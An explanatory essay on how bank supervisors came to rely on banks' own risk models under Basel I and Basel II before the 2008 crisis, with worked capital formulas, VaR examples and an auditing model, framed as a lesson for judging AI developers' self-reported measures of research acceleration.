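# Bank supervisors' reliance on banks' own risk models before the 2008 crisis, and its lessons for judging AI developers' measures of acceleration

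## How banks' own models came to set their capital requirements

Bank capital, mainly shareholders' equity, is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose money. Nearly every country with an active banking market requires banks to hold a minimum amount of it. At first governments set that minimum by simple rules. Between 1996 and 2008, authorities in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere changed the rules to let large banks and securities firms use their own statistical models to estimate the risks that determined the minimum. Supervisors, the public bodies that examine individual firms and can demand changes, had to check the models. At several of the firms that failed or were rescued in 2008, supervisors had too little data, staff or legal power to do this well. Governments now have a similar difficulty with artificial intelligence (AI).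 They want to know how much AI systems speed up the research that produces new AI systems, and most of the figures come from the companies that build them.

### What capital does

Take a bank with assets of 100, in billions of dollars.

| Assets | | Funding | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 40 | Deposits and borrowing | 95 |
| Home mortgages | 40 | Capital | 5 |
| Loans to other banks | 10 | | |
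| Government bonds | 10 | | |
| **Total** | **100** | **Total** | **100** |

If companies fail to repay 3 of the 40 they borrowed, the bank has assets of 97 and still owes 95, so its capital shrinks to 2 and depositors lose nothing. If companies fail to repay 6, the bank has assets of 94, owes 95 and is insolvent.

Shareholders have a reason to keep the 5 small, because if the bank earns 1 a year, their return is 20% on capital of 5 and 40% on capital of 2.5. Much of the loss from a failure falls on others, such as depositors and the public fund that insures them, so owners left to themselves will tend to choose less capital than the public would want. But too high a requirement can hold back lending, as the Bank for International Settlements noted in *G10 central bank governors and heads of supervision endorse the publication of...* (2004).

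A minimum ratio is calculated from figures that the bank itself reports, so the rule alone cannot catch a bank that overstates its capital. Suppose the managers of the example bank value their company loans at 40 when borrowers will repay only 36. The bank reports capital of 5 and passes, though its real capital is 1. An examiner can read the loan files, ask why the managers expect full repayment, press them to write the loans down, and demand more capital than the minimum. Supervisors' power to insist on these steps varied considerably with the law they worked under.

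### The flat weights of 1988

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision set the first international minimum for bank capital in 1988. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10) industrial countries had created the committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany. The committee has traced the 1988 agreement to the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s, when its members feared that the capital ratios of the main international banks were falling while risks were rising. Its members agree on standards that are not legally binding, and each country then writes them into its own rules.

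The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now usually called Basel I, gave each kind of asset a risk weight, a percentage meant to reflect how risky it was. There were only five: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. Bonds of the governments of rich countries got 0%, most loans to banks 20%, home mortgages 50% and loans to companies 100%. The sum of a bank's assets after weighting is its risk-weighted assets, and capital had to reach 8% of that sum by the end of 1992. For the example bank:

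(40 × 100%) + (40 × 50%) + (10 × 20%) + (10 × 0%) = 62

and 8% of 62 is just under 5, so the bank passes. At least half of the 8% had to be core capital, meaning equity and published reserves. The rest could include weaker items, such as long-term debt that ranks behind a bank's other borrowing. The bank could therefore have met the standard with core capital of about 2.5 against assets of 100.

The Committee weighted assets by risk instead of simply dividing capital by total assets. It argued that a plain ratio would deter banks from holding safe assets, make comparisons between countries less fair and be harder to extend to commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet. It also admitted that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements", and warned that capital ratios judged in isolation could mislead. The standard's simplicity made it easier for other countries to adopt, and more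 than 100 countries are believed to have adopted it in some form.

The rule's crudeness gave banks two ways around it. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues examined both in a review for the Basel Committee of the evidence on the 1988 standard. A bank could move into riskier assets within the same risk weight, because a loan to a shaky company needed no more capital than a loan to a sound one. Or it could rearrange its assets so that its capital requirement fell but its risk did not, a practice bankers call regulatory capital arbitrage.

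A numerical example shows how the second worked. Suppose a bank has lent 50 to strong companies and 50 to weak ones. It estimates that it needs capital of 1% against the first group and 15% against the second, a total of 8. The 1988 rule also requires 8. The bank then bundles the loans to strong companies and sells them to investors as securities, which is called securitisation. The rule now requires 4, but the bank's own estimate falls only to 7.5. If the bank holds 6, it can report a capital ratio of 12%, one and a half times the minimum, while holding a fifth less than it thinks prudent.

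Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reported in *The Role of Capital in Optimal Banking Supervision and Regulation* (1998) that large banks' internal capital figures for individual company loans ran from less than 1% to well over 30%, against the rule's flat 8%, and that securitisation was the main tool for exploiting the gap. He did not think all of this arbitrage was harmful, because where the rule demanded far too much capital against a safe loan, arbitrage let the bank stay in a business that it would otherwise have had to drop. He worried more that, because of arbitrage, outsiders could learn less and less from the published capital ratio about how close a bank was to failing.

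### The case for using the banks' own figures

Banks' own models seemed to offer a remedy. Large banks already estimated, for their own purposes, how likely losses of each size were, and set aside enough capital to cover 99.9% or more of that distribution. If the legal requirement followed those estimates, a bank would gain nothing by selling its safe loans and keeping its risky ones. Greenspan also argued that supervisors could not hope to do their job without the best analytical tools available, and that adding more arbitrary rules would be counterproductive. But two Federal Reserve economists, David Jones and John Mingo, had that same day set out doubts about the reliability of the credit risk models then in use, and Greenspan expected that a bank-wide system based on such models could take a great deal of time and effort.

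The banks' internal figures were informative partly because no legal requirement depended on them. Once a lower estimate of risk brings a lower capital requirement, the people who produce the estimate have a reason to understate the risk. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) make this objection in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* and add that the models' complexity makes such understatement very difficult for an outsider to detect. Whether the benefit of using banks' own models outweighed this danger depended on how well supervisors could check the numbers.

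### From trading books to loans, 1996 to 2004

Regulators began with trading books, the securities and derivatives that a bank holds in order to buy and sell them. Market prices move daily, so estimates of trading risk can soon be compared with results. The Basel Committee proposed a fixed method in 1993, but banks asked to use their own models instead. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) allowed them to calculate the requirement from value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Some banks argued that their models were precise enough to need no safety margin, but the Committee disagreed and required them to multiply their average VaR by three. The change was to take effect by the end of 1997. The United States went further, and the Federal Register's *Risk-Based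 Capital Standards* (1996) required any bank with significant market risk to use its own VaR model.

The use of internal models next spread from commercial banks to investment banks such as Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, which traded securities and funded themselves largely by borrowing in the markets. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already set capital rules for their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade for customers and for the firm. In 2004 it created the voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entity programme, which the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) describes. A firm that joined could replace the standard capital calculation for its broker-dealer with an alternative method that drew on its own models. In exchange, the parent company accepted SEC supervision of the whole group, unless it already had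 a principal regulator. The programme set no limit on the firms' leverage.

In June 2004, after almost six years of preparation, the Basel Committee published Basel II, which extended the use of banks' own risk estimates from trading positions to ordinary loans. Basel II has three "pillars". Pillar 1 sets minimum capital requirements. Under Pillar 2, supervisors review each bank's own assessment of its risks and decide whether it should hold more than the minimum. Pillar 3 requires banks to publish information about their risks and capital, so that investors can reward prudent banks and penalise the others.

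Pillar 1 gave banks two ways to set the risk weights on their loans. Under the standardised approach, the rules or outside credit ratings fixed the weights. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could instead use the internal ratings-based approach (IRB), in which its own estimates determined them. In the simpler of IRB's two versions, a bank estimated only the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimated other quantities, including loss given default (LGD), the share of a loan that it expects to lose if the borrower defaults.

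The Committee intended to keep total required capital about the same while offering lower requirements to banks that adopted the more advanced methods. It could do both only if requirements rose elsewhere. European officials, however, expected requirements to fall. Charlie McCreevy, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, told the European Parliament of an estimate that banks' requirements would drop by €80 billion to €120 billion, as the trade news site Risk.net reported in *European Parliament gives green light to Basel II*.

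### Who was under which rules in 2008

The European Union made Basel II law through a directive that applied to both banks and investment firms. According to the European Parliament's *Investment firms and credit institutions*, the simpler approaches were to apply from 2007 and the most advanced from 2008, and banks could stay on the old rules until the end of 2007. Behn and colleagues report that in Germany only very large banks chose IRB, because the models were expensive to build and certify. They also report that supervisors approved IRB one loan portfolio at a time, so a bank could be using its own estimates for some loans while others awaited approval.

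The United States moved later. Its final rule, summarised in *Risk-Based Capital Rules* (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), 2007), took effect on 1 April 2008. It required some banks to use IRB and permitted others to do so, with a three-year transition. The agencies also kept the leverage ratio, a minimum ratio of capital to total exposures without risk weights, as CU Times reported in *Basel II Steaming Ahead, Johnson Says Encouraging for CU Capital Reform* (2007). In November 2007 the Federal Reserve (2007) still referred to the first transition year for "core" banks, those required to adopt the new methods, as a future event. Lehman Brothers announced its bankruptcy filing on 15 September 2008, less than six months after the rule took effect.

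Several agencies shared the work of supervision in the United States, and a bank's legal charter decided much of who examined it:

- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, oversaw banks with a national charter.
- The Federal Reserve oversaw companies that own banks, which made it the consolidated supervisor (the one responsible for a whole group) of Citigroup and JP Morgan Chase. It also examined some state-chartered banks.
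- The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw savings institutions, whose main business was home mortgages, and the companies that owned them. The insurance group AIG owned one, and so the OTS became consolidated supervisor of a firm whose near-collapse in September 2008 had little to do with savings accounts.
- The SEC oversaw the five investment banks in its programme that had no other principal regulator: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

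Citigroup and JP Morgan had also joined the SEC's programme, but the Federal Reserve remained responsible for those two. In the United Kingdom, one body, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), supervised banks, insurers and securities firms, and decided which British banks could use IRB.

| Firms, early September 2008 | Consolidated supervisor | Capital against loans | Capital against trading positions |
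|---|---|---|---|
| Large US commercial banking groups | Federal Reserve | Basel I weights, with a leverage ratio | Own VaR models |
| US investment banks in the SEC programme | SEC | Own models, under the 2004 programme | Own models, under the 2004 programme |
| Large European banks with approval | National supervisor (FSA in the UK) | IRB for approved portfolios, standardised approach for the rest | Own VaR models, where approved |
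| Smaller European banks | National supervisor | Mostly the standardised approach | Mostly fixed rules |

By then JP Morgan had bought Bear Stearns in a March rescue that the Federal Reserve helped to finance. Before the end of September, Bank of America had agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had won approval to become bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve.

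These dates limit what can be blamed on Basel II. The big American commercial banks made their mortgage loans under the flat weights of 1988, and had used securitisation to get around those weights for at least a decade. Even in Europe, banks made most of the loans they held in 2008 before any supervisor had approved an IRB model. The case against banks' own models is stronger for the investment banks and for trading books, where American banks had used such models for ten years and held some of the mortgage securities. The evidence on IRB itself comes mostly from Europe, and much of it is from after the panic. Behn and colleagues, for instance, followed German banks' loans until 2012.

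## How a bank's estimate was turned into a capital requirement

Banks had more freedom in estimating trading risk than loan risk. Under the 1996 rule, a bank built the whole VaR model, and regulators set only how cautious the estimate had to be and how much to multiply it by. Under IRB, regulators wrote the formula and the bank supplied some of its inputs. In both cases, a lower estimate from the bank meant a lower capital requirement.

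### The formula for loans to companies

Large banks' own credit models measured the risk of a whole portfolio, so the capital needed for a loan depended on the bank's other loans. According to the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), a rule that worked this way would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. The Committee chose a formula in which the requirement for a loan depends on that loan alone, so the formula takes no account of concentration. A bank that has lent half its money to property developers gets the same risk weight for a given loan as a bank that has spread its lending widely. The Committee left supervisors to deal with concentrated lending under Pillar 2.

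For loans to large companies, the Basel Committee's *Basel II* (2006), the consolidated text of the agreement, sets out the following formula, slightly rearranged here:

K = [LGD × N(z) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b)

z = (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)

R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

K is the capital that the bank must hold for each euro lent. N(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is below z. G is the inverse of N, so it turns a probability back into a value of z. To get risk-weighted assets, the bank multiplies K by the amount of the loan and by 12.5. Since 12.5 is 1 divided by 8%, a minimum of 8% of risk-weighted assets equals K for each euro lent.

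| Input | Meaning | Who sets it, foundation version | Who sets it, advanced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | Average share of borrowers in the same rating grade that default within a year, in normal conditions | Bank | Bank |
| LGD | Share of the loan that the bank loses after a default, in a downturn | Rules: 45% for ordinary unsecured loans, 75% for loans that rank behind other debts | Bank |
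| Exposure at default | What the borrower will owe when it defaults, including sums it is likely to draw before then | Rules | Bank |
| Maturity (M) | Remaining life of the loan in years | Rules: normally 2.5 | Bank |
| Correlation (R) | How closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy | Rules | Rules |
| Confidence level | How bad a year the capital must cover | Rules: 99.9% | Rules: 99.9% |

Loans to households had no foundation version, so a bank using IRB supplied its own PD, LGD and exposure at default for mortgages and credit cards from the start.

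The core of the formula comes from a model that the economist Robert Merton published in 1974, in which a company defaults if its assets become worth less than its debts. G(PD) converts the bank's estimate into the fall in asset value that would cause a default. R sets how much of any such fall comes from the state of the economy, which affects all borrowers, and how much comes from the company's own troubles. G(0.999) represents an economy so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse, and N(z) is the share of similar borrowers that would default in such a year.

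Multiplying N(z) by LGD gives the bank's loss rate in that terrible year. The formula then subtracts PD × LGD, the loss rate in an average year, because banks should cover average losses from the interest they charge and from provisions (money set aside in advance). Finally, it adds capital for longer loans, because their borrowers' finances have more time to deteriorate.

The correlation runs from 24% for the safest companies down to 12% for the riskiest. The Committee derived these limits from default records that G10 supervisors held, and it reasoned that a weak company's survival depends more on its own problems than on the economy. It lowered the correlation by up to four percentage points for companies with sales below €50 million. The 99.9% level means that losses should exceed a bank's capital once in a thousand years. The Committee said it chose such a high level partly because some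 of the capital that counted towards the minimum was of a weaker kind, and partly to protect against errors in the banks' own estimates.

### A loan of 100 million

Suppose a bank has lent €100 million to a large company for 2.5 years, with an LGD of 45%, and estimates the PD at 1%. The formula gives a correlation of 19.3%, and in the one-in-a-thousand year 14.0% of such borrowers would default. With 45% lost on each defaulted loan, the loss is €6.31 million. Subtracting the average loss of €0.45 million leaves €5.86 million, and the adjustment for maturity raises that by 26%, to €7.39 million. The risk weight is then 92%, a little less than the 100% of Basel I.

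If the bank instead estimates the PD at 0.5% and nothing else changes, the requirement falls to €5.57 million. The table adds the same calculation for a riskier company, at a PD of 3% and then 2.5%.

| PD | Correlation | Defaults in the one-in-a-thousand year | Risk weight | Capital on €100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 21.3% | 9.8% | 69.61% | €5.57 million |
| 1% | 19.3% | 14.0% | 92.32% | €7.39 million |
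| 2.5% | 15.4% | 20.9% | 122.16% | €9.77 million |
| 3% | 14.7% | 22.5% | 128.44% | €10.28 million |

The four risk weights match those in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), which reproduces a table annexed to Basel II. They leave out a scaling factor, which the Committee put at 1.06 in 2006. Including it would raise each weight by 6%.

### Where a lower estimate saves the most

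Cutting the PD by half a percentage point reduces the required capital by €1.82 million on the safer loan but by only €0.50 million on the riskier one. The curve is even steeper for the safest companies. Raising the PD from 0.03%, the lowest the rules allowed for a company, to 0.05% adds 5.2 percentage points to the risk weight. Raising it from 10% to 15%, a change 250 times as large, adds only 28 points.

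This holds for cuts of equal size in percentage points. If a bank instead halves its estimate, the requirement on a €100 million loan falls more for riskier borrowers. It falls by €0.8 million when the estimate goes from 0.1% to 0.05%, by €1.8 million from 1% to 0.5%, and by €2.2 million from 5% to 2.5%. As a share of the original requirement, the saving is still largest for the safest borrower, at 34%, compared with 25% and 18% for the other two.

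Small differences between low PDs are also hard to check. Among 1,000 companies, a bank should see about ten defaults a year if the true PD is 1% and about five if it is 0.5%. A year with seven defaults fits either estimate. So for each percentage point by which a bank understated PD, the formula lowered required capital most at low PDs, where default records were least useful for checking the estimate.

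A bank can use the €1.82 million of capital it saves to lend more. With €7.39 million of capital, it can lend €100 million if it puts the PD at 1%, or almost €133 million if it puts the PD at 0.5%. If the true PD is still 1% and the bank holds only such loans, its losses would exceed what it has set aside about once in 250 years instead of once in 1,000, on the formula's own assumptions and leaving out the adjustment for maturity. The 99.9% confidence level provides a margin for error, but that margin shrinks as the reported PD falls.

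A low PD also weakened a second check. Basel II required an IRB bank to compare its provisions with its expected losses and deduct any shortfall from its capital. But the bank calculated expected losses from the same PD. In the example, halving the PD halves the expected loss from €450,000 to €225,000, so the bank could hold half the provisions without a deduction.

In the advanced version, the bank could also lower its LGD estimate, which reduced the requirement in exact proportion. Lowering it from 45% to 36% cut the capital required for a loan to any company by a fifth. The rules gave less protection here than for PD. The formula converted a normal-year PD into a bad-year one, but the Committee wrote no similar conversion for LGD because banks' methods of estimating it were still developing. Instead, it asked each bank to estimate its own losses on a default in a downturn.

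The Basel Committee acknowledged in its explanatory note that banks wanted low capital requirements. In Basel II, it told each bank to decide when to adopt the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach on practical grounds, and not from "a desire to adopt a Pillar 1 approach that minimises its capital charge". But the Committee was also offering lower requirements to encourage banks to adopt the more advanced methods.

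A bank can understate a probability of default (PD) without lying. An analyst has to decide which years of data to use, how to treat a group of borrowers with no defaults, and which grade to give a doubtful company. Each choice may be defensible, but if most of them lower the estimate, it can end up well below the true probability.

### The rule for trading books

For trading positions, the Committee told banks what their models had to estimate and left them to choose the method. Every day, a bank had to calculate its 99% VaR, the loss it had an estimated 1% chance of exceeding over ten trading days, using at least one year of past prices. Its capital requirement was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR over the last sixty business days. The multiplier rose above three for a bank whose losses had exceeded its estimates too often.

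Suppose a bank's model estimates its one-day VaR at €10 million. Banks could scale this up to ten days, usually by multiplying it by the square root of ten, which gives €31.6 million. If the estimate has been the same for sixty days, the requirement is three times the ten-day figure, or €94.9 million. Each €1 million cut from the one-day estimate therefore lowers the requirement by about €9.5 million.

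The average made the requirement slow to change. If the one-day VaR doubles overnight to €20 million, the ten-day figure becomes €63.2 million, which is still below three times the average. The requirement rises from €94.9 million to only €96.4 million on the first day, and takes about three months to double.

The Basel Committee gave several reasons for the multiplier. Large price moves happen more often than the bell curve implies, and past prices may be a poor guide to future ones. Models also did not account for trading within the day or sudden events such as a company's collapse. Most of them did not capture the risk that a bond's issuer would default, so the Committee added a separate charge for specific risk, the risk of a particular security rather than of the market in general. The OCC (1996) applied the same formula, with a specific-risk add-on, to American national banks.

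The Basel Committee (1996) estimated from the portfolios of several major banks that, even with the multiplier, the banks' models would generally produce lower capital requirements than its fixed method. It thought this appropriate because the models accounted for the benefit of spreading investments and banks needed a reason to build good ones. But a low figure might reflect a well-diversified portfolio, an optimistic model or both, and supervisors had to examine the model to tell which.

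### How a calm year lowers VaR

A VaR model can give a low figure even if its mathematics is sound, because its data may include too few bad days. Suppose a bank holds €1 billion of shares, and that over a calm year the standard deviation of their daily price changes was 0.5%. If those changes follow a bell curve, a loss larger than 2.33 standard deviations occurs on one day in a hundred, so the one-day VaR is €11.6 million. The next table compares this with the VaR the bank would report for the same shares using data from other years.

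| Past prices used | Daily standard deviation | One-day VaR | Capital requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calm year | 0.5% | €11.6 million | €110 million |
| Three calm years and one turbulent one | 0.87% | €20.1 million | €191 million |
| One turbulent year | 1.5% | €34.9 million | €331 million |

A bank could move from the second row to the first by dropping its three oldest years of data, if they included the turbulent year. The rule allowed this because it required only one year. If the turbulence then returned, the loss that the portfolio should exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods would be €110 million. This would equal the capital that the bank held, so the multiplier would no longer provide any margin.

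The Basel Committee warned in 1996 that a short period of data could lead to a very low measure of risk if the market had been unusually stable at the time. But it also noted that a model that uses a long history responds slowly when conditions change, so it settled on a minimum of one year as a compromise. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) objected that banks treated this minimum as a maximum. It cited work by Daníelsson in which forecasts were more precise with longer histories, such as ten years.

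### The objection of 2001

The seven authors, most of them at the London School of Economics, were answering the Committee's request for comments on its draft of Basel II. Their main objection, which more data would not have met, was that banks' models treated market risk as weather forecasters treat the weather, as something the forecast does not affect. But market prices depend on what banks and other traders do, and traders act on their forecasts. In quiet times this matters little, because some are buying while others are selling. In a crisis, firms with similar models may all decide to sell at once, causing the losses that the models had treated as very unlikely.

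Capital rules could make this worse. If markets turn turbulent and stay that way, the requirement for the bank with €1 billion of shares rises over sixty business days from €110 million to €331 million. If the bank held just enough capital for a calm year, it must raise €221 million from shareholders at a bad moment or sell two thirds of the shares. Other banks with the same data are in the same position, and their selling lowers prices further and raises the next VaR estimate. The paper added that the rules also restricted firms that would otherwise have been willing to buy.

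They offered evidence from simulations and from history. Daníelsson and others simulated a market in which traders must obey a VaR limit. With the limit, prices fell further after a shock and took longer to recover, and in some cases the market collapsed when it would otherwise have survived. In October 1998, the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days, after many banks and funds that had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets all tried to close those positions at once. In the crash of 1987, institutions following the same hedging strategy had tried to sell futures at the same time.

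These episodes support the claim that similar strategies can turn a fall into a crash, but they are weaker evidence against capital rules. The crash of 1987 came a decade before banks had to hold capital based on VaR, and many of the firms that had borrowed yen were hedge funds or ordinary companies, which those rules did not cover. The only evidence offered that VaR limits themselves could cause a collapse came from the simulations.

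The paper also criticised VaR because it gives the threshold that losses should rarely cross, but not how far beyond it they may go. For example, a contract that earns a small fee and has a 0.7% chance of losing €100 million over ten days has a 99% VaR of zero, because 0.7% is less than 1%. A bank could therefore use such contracts to move its risk beyond the threshold, where it needed no capital. If the bank holds two such contracts whose losses are independent, the chance of at least one loss is 1.4%, and the VaR rises to about €100 million. So adding up the VaR of separate positions that each look safe can give far too low a total.

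Daníelsson and colleagues also expected the IRB formula to make banks lend too much at the top of the cycle and too little at the bottom. Companies default less in good times, so banks' estimates of PD would fall in a boom and rise in a recession. For the €100 million loan, a rise in PD from 0.5% to 1% raises the requirement by a third, at a time when losses are already reducing the bank's capital. During a transition period, the final text let supervisors accept PDs based on as little as two years of data, which could easily all be good years. Taylor and Goodhart (2004), in *Procyclicality and volatility in the financial system*, thought these swings in lending might have to be accepted in return for a real benefit, a more accurate picture of which banks were taking more risk.

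### The reply that flat weights were no better

Daníelsson and colleagues accepted that the Basel II draft went a long way towards fixing the main defects of Basel I, including requirements that ignored differences in risk. Supporters of Basel II made the same point their main argument. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2008) called the new rules a "significant and necessary improvement", because the old ones ran counter to the way banks managed their loans. After the crisis, the financial consultant Karen Shaw Petrou went further, arguing in *Don't Blame the Whole Mess on Basel II* that the worst thing about Basel II was that Basel I had lasted so long before it.

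The case is strong, within limits. Banks had been using securitisation to get around the flat weights since at least the 1990s, as Greenspan had described. Under Basel I, a bank that sold a €100 million loan it had made to a very safe company, with a PD of 0.05%, freed €8 million of capital. Under IRB it would free €1.6 million, so it would have far less to gain from the sale.

Arbitrage of the flat weights is a reason to make capital requirements follow risk, but it does not show that banks' estimates will be right, least of all in a crisis. A bank can rank its borrowers correctly, and so have no incentive to get rid of its safest loans, while setting every borrower's probability of default too low.

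Jarrow (2006), in *A Critique of Revised Basel II*, argued that the credit risk formula was a poor approximation to an ideal rule, and that regulators should use it alongside the existing, cruder requirements instead of replacing them. The United States did something similar when it kept its leverage ratio.

The London critics also had a more practical worry. Banks had hired teams of trained statisticians to build their risk systems, and credit models were far more complicated than trading models. The critics thought regulators in large rich countries might manage to train enough people to evaluate such models, but regulators in poorer countries probably could not.

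## Deciding whether to approve a bank's model

A bank needed its supervisor's permission to use IRB. The supervisor had to decide whether the bank's estimates were good enough to set a legal requirement, and had to do so before most of the loans had been repaid or gone bad.

### What a bank had to show

Basel II required "reasonably accurate and consistent quantitative estimates of risk" and left each country to turn this into a procedure. Behn and colleagues describe Germany's procedure in detail.

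A bank first agreed with its supervisor, several years ahead, on the order in which its loan portfolios would move to IRB. Banks usually started with the kinds of lending they did most, where they had the most records of past defaults. For loans to companies, a typical model related past defaults to figures in the borrowers' accounts, such as equity or sales growth, and used that relationship to give each current borrower a PD.

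The bank then had to prove that it had used the model in its own lending decisions and risk management for at least three years, and that the model neither over- nor underpredicted defaults. Supervisors withheld approval until they trusted the model, which often meant waiting for more data. Banks had to move a whole portfolio to the model at once, so they could not pick out individual loans, and they could not return to the fixed weights later, even if their own estimates of risk rose.

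After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year and adjust it if its estimates did not fit actual default rates. Supervisors also audited the bank on site. Loan officers could overrule a probability of default that looked unreasonable, but if they did so too often, the supervisor could tell the bank to revise the model.

The American agencies planned a similar procedure, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, examined in *Risk-Based Capital* (2007). People independent of a model's builders had to evaluate it, and the supervisor could then review their work. In 2000 the OCC had advised such evaluators to check a model's logic, compare the model with others and compare its predictions with later events. Before switching to the new rules, a bank also had to calculate its capital requirement under the old and new rules side by side, and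 satisfy its supervisor for four quarters in a row. The SEC, by contrast, approved Bear Stearns's use of its own models before it had finished inspecting the firm.

| Condition | What it could establish | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data | How often similar borrowers had defaulted | Whether the data included a severe downturn |
| Real use inside the bank | That the bank trusted the model with its own money | Whether the bank had built it with capital requirements in mind |
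| Independent validation | That someone other than the builders had checked it | Whether the bank's own employees would insist on a costly change |
| Estimates neither too high nor too low | That past predictions had been about right | Whether they would stay right after approval |

The condition about use was the cleverest of the four, because a model that a bank relies on when it lends will cost the bank money if it is wrong. But by 2004, when the Basel Committee published the final text, large banks knew that their estimates would soon determine their capital requirements. So in the three years before the first German approvals in 2007, they already had the incentive to underestimate risk that the condition was meant to exclude.

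The data condition was also open to argument. The American agencies wanted at least five to seven years of data, including a downturn. GAO asked several large banks whether the 2001 recession was severe enough to count. Officials at one bank thought it was, those at another were unsure, and those at a third thought it probably was not.

Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied adopted IRB, but they accounted for about half of the loans. By 2008, supervisors had already approved IRB for 78% of those banks' lending relationships with companies. Defaults on those loans later exceeded the approved estimates.

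### What the American agencies learned from a trial run

American agencies had unusually good warning of what approval would do to required capital. In October 2004 the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC and the OTS began the fourth quantitative impact study (QIS-4), in which 26 institutions calculated what Basel II would require of them. The Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006) reported that total required capital would fall by 15.5% overall, and by more than 26% at half of the institutions. Required core capital would fall by more than 31% at half of them.

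| Type of loan | Change in required capital | Average risk weight, middle half of institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies, banks and governments | −22% | 21% to 54% |
| Smaller companies | −27% | 51% to 89% |
| Ordinary home mortgages | −61% | 8% to 24% |
| Credit lines secured on homes | −74% | 9% to 34% |
| Credit cards | +66% | 77% to 132% |

Some of this fall was the intended reward for adopting the advanced methods. The agencies needed to know how much of the rest came from optimistic inputs, but could not work it out. Only a handful of banks had based their LGD estimates on a downturn, as the rules required, and many had less than five years of data. The economy was also doing well in 2004, and the agencies thought that requirements for some portfolios could swing by 20% or more between good and bad times. Other factors raised the requirements. Few banks had systems that could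 identify all their eligible collateral and guarantees, and a few that lacked data had deliberately chosen cautious figures.

The spread between banks was easier to interpret. The agencies asked some participants for their estimates on the same large loans, which several banks had funded together. The resulting capital requirements differed significantly, and certain banks' requirements tended to be lower than the others'. Banks' estimates also differed for mortgages with identical features, such as credit score and ratio of loan to house value. The agencies concluded that differences in banks' data and methods explained more of the spread than differences in what they had lent.

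Part of the trouble was that the participants had no final rules to follow and nobody had checked the returns they submitted. But the agencies also found that choices the rules allowed, such as which years of data to use, could materially change the capital requirement for a loan. A supervisor who examined two banks separately could therefore find that both had followed the rules and approve both models, even though one produced a much lower requirement than the other for the same loan.

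The agencies responded by delaying Basel II and adding safeguards. Over three transition years, a bank's capital requirement could not fall below 95%, then 90%, then 85% of its requirement under the old rules, and the agencies said they would change the new rules if total requirements fell by 10% or more. The Basel Committee's floors were lower, at 90% and then 80% over two years. A later international study found a 7.1% fall in requirements under the advanced approach, but committee members refused to make any adjustment, as Risk.net reported in *QIS5 results show US right to worry*.

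### Whether supervisors could judge the models

GAO supported going ahead, because the safeguards would limit the damage and the agencies needed results from a working system to judge it. But GAO also warned that banks' credit models were relatively unproven for setting legal requirements. The Federal Reserve and the OCC had been looking at such models since the 1990s, but only to see how banks managed risk.

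Agency officials told GAO that examiners would have to make harder judgements and apply them consistently across banks. The agencies had set up national teams of quantitative specialists and trained staff on topics including how a bank might manipulate its Basel II systems. But they were competing for specialists with each other and with the banks, and GAO judged that the agencies faced tighter limits on hiring than the banks did.

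New financial products had no default history, so banks estimated their risk by simulation, by comparison with similar products or by expert judgement. No bank had received formal guidance on whether this was acceptable. Officials at several banks told GAO that such products were too small a part of their lending to matter much.

GAO recommended that the agencies settle the open questions, including how to treat portfolios with too little data, for which it suggested heavier risk weights or a simpler approach. It also recommended that they consult again if the final rule changed materially, report publicly on progress at least once a year, and reconsider after the transition whether to rely on the advanced approaches at all. The Federal Reserve agreed to all four recommendations. The OCC, the FDIC and the OTS promised only to consider them, and the FDIC and the OTS asked for a standardised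 approach to be open to every American bank. The Treasury objected that another consultation would cause delay. GAO was still asking for answers in a second report, *Risk-Based Capital* (2008), dated three days before Lehman's bankruptcy filing.

### How much checking honest reporting requires

A supervisor with too few specialists to examine every estimate needs to know how many it must examine to keep banks honest. Economists treat this as an auditing problem, like a tax office deciding how many returns to inspect.

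Take the €100 million loan from the last section. By halving its PD from 1% to 0.5%, the bank saves €1.82 million of capital. Suppose capital costs the bank ten cents more per euro each year than borrowing does, so the saving is worth €182,000 a year. The supervisor inspects the estimate in one year out of five and always spots an understatement. If the only consequence is that the bank must correct its figure, understating pays: the bank keeps the saving in four years out of five and loses nothing in the fifth. To make honesty worthwhile, the supervisor needs a penalty as well:

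smallest sufficient penalty = yearly saving × (1 − p) ÷ p

where p is the chance of being caught in a given year. With p at 20%, the penalty must be at least €728,000. If inspectors miss half of the understatements they look at, p falls to 10% and the penalty must be at least €1.64 million. So a supervisor with weak penalties has to inspect far more often, and one that can only demand corrections would have to catch every case.

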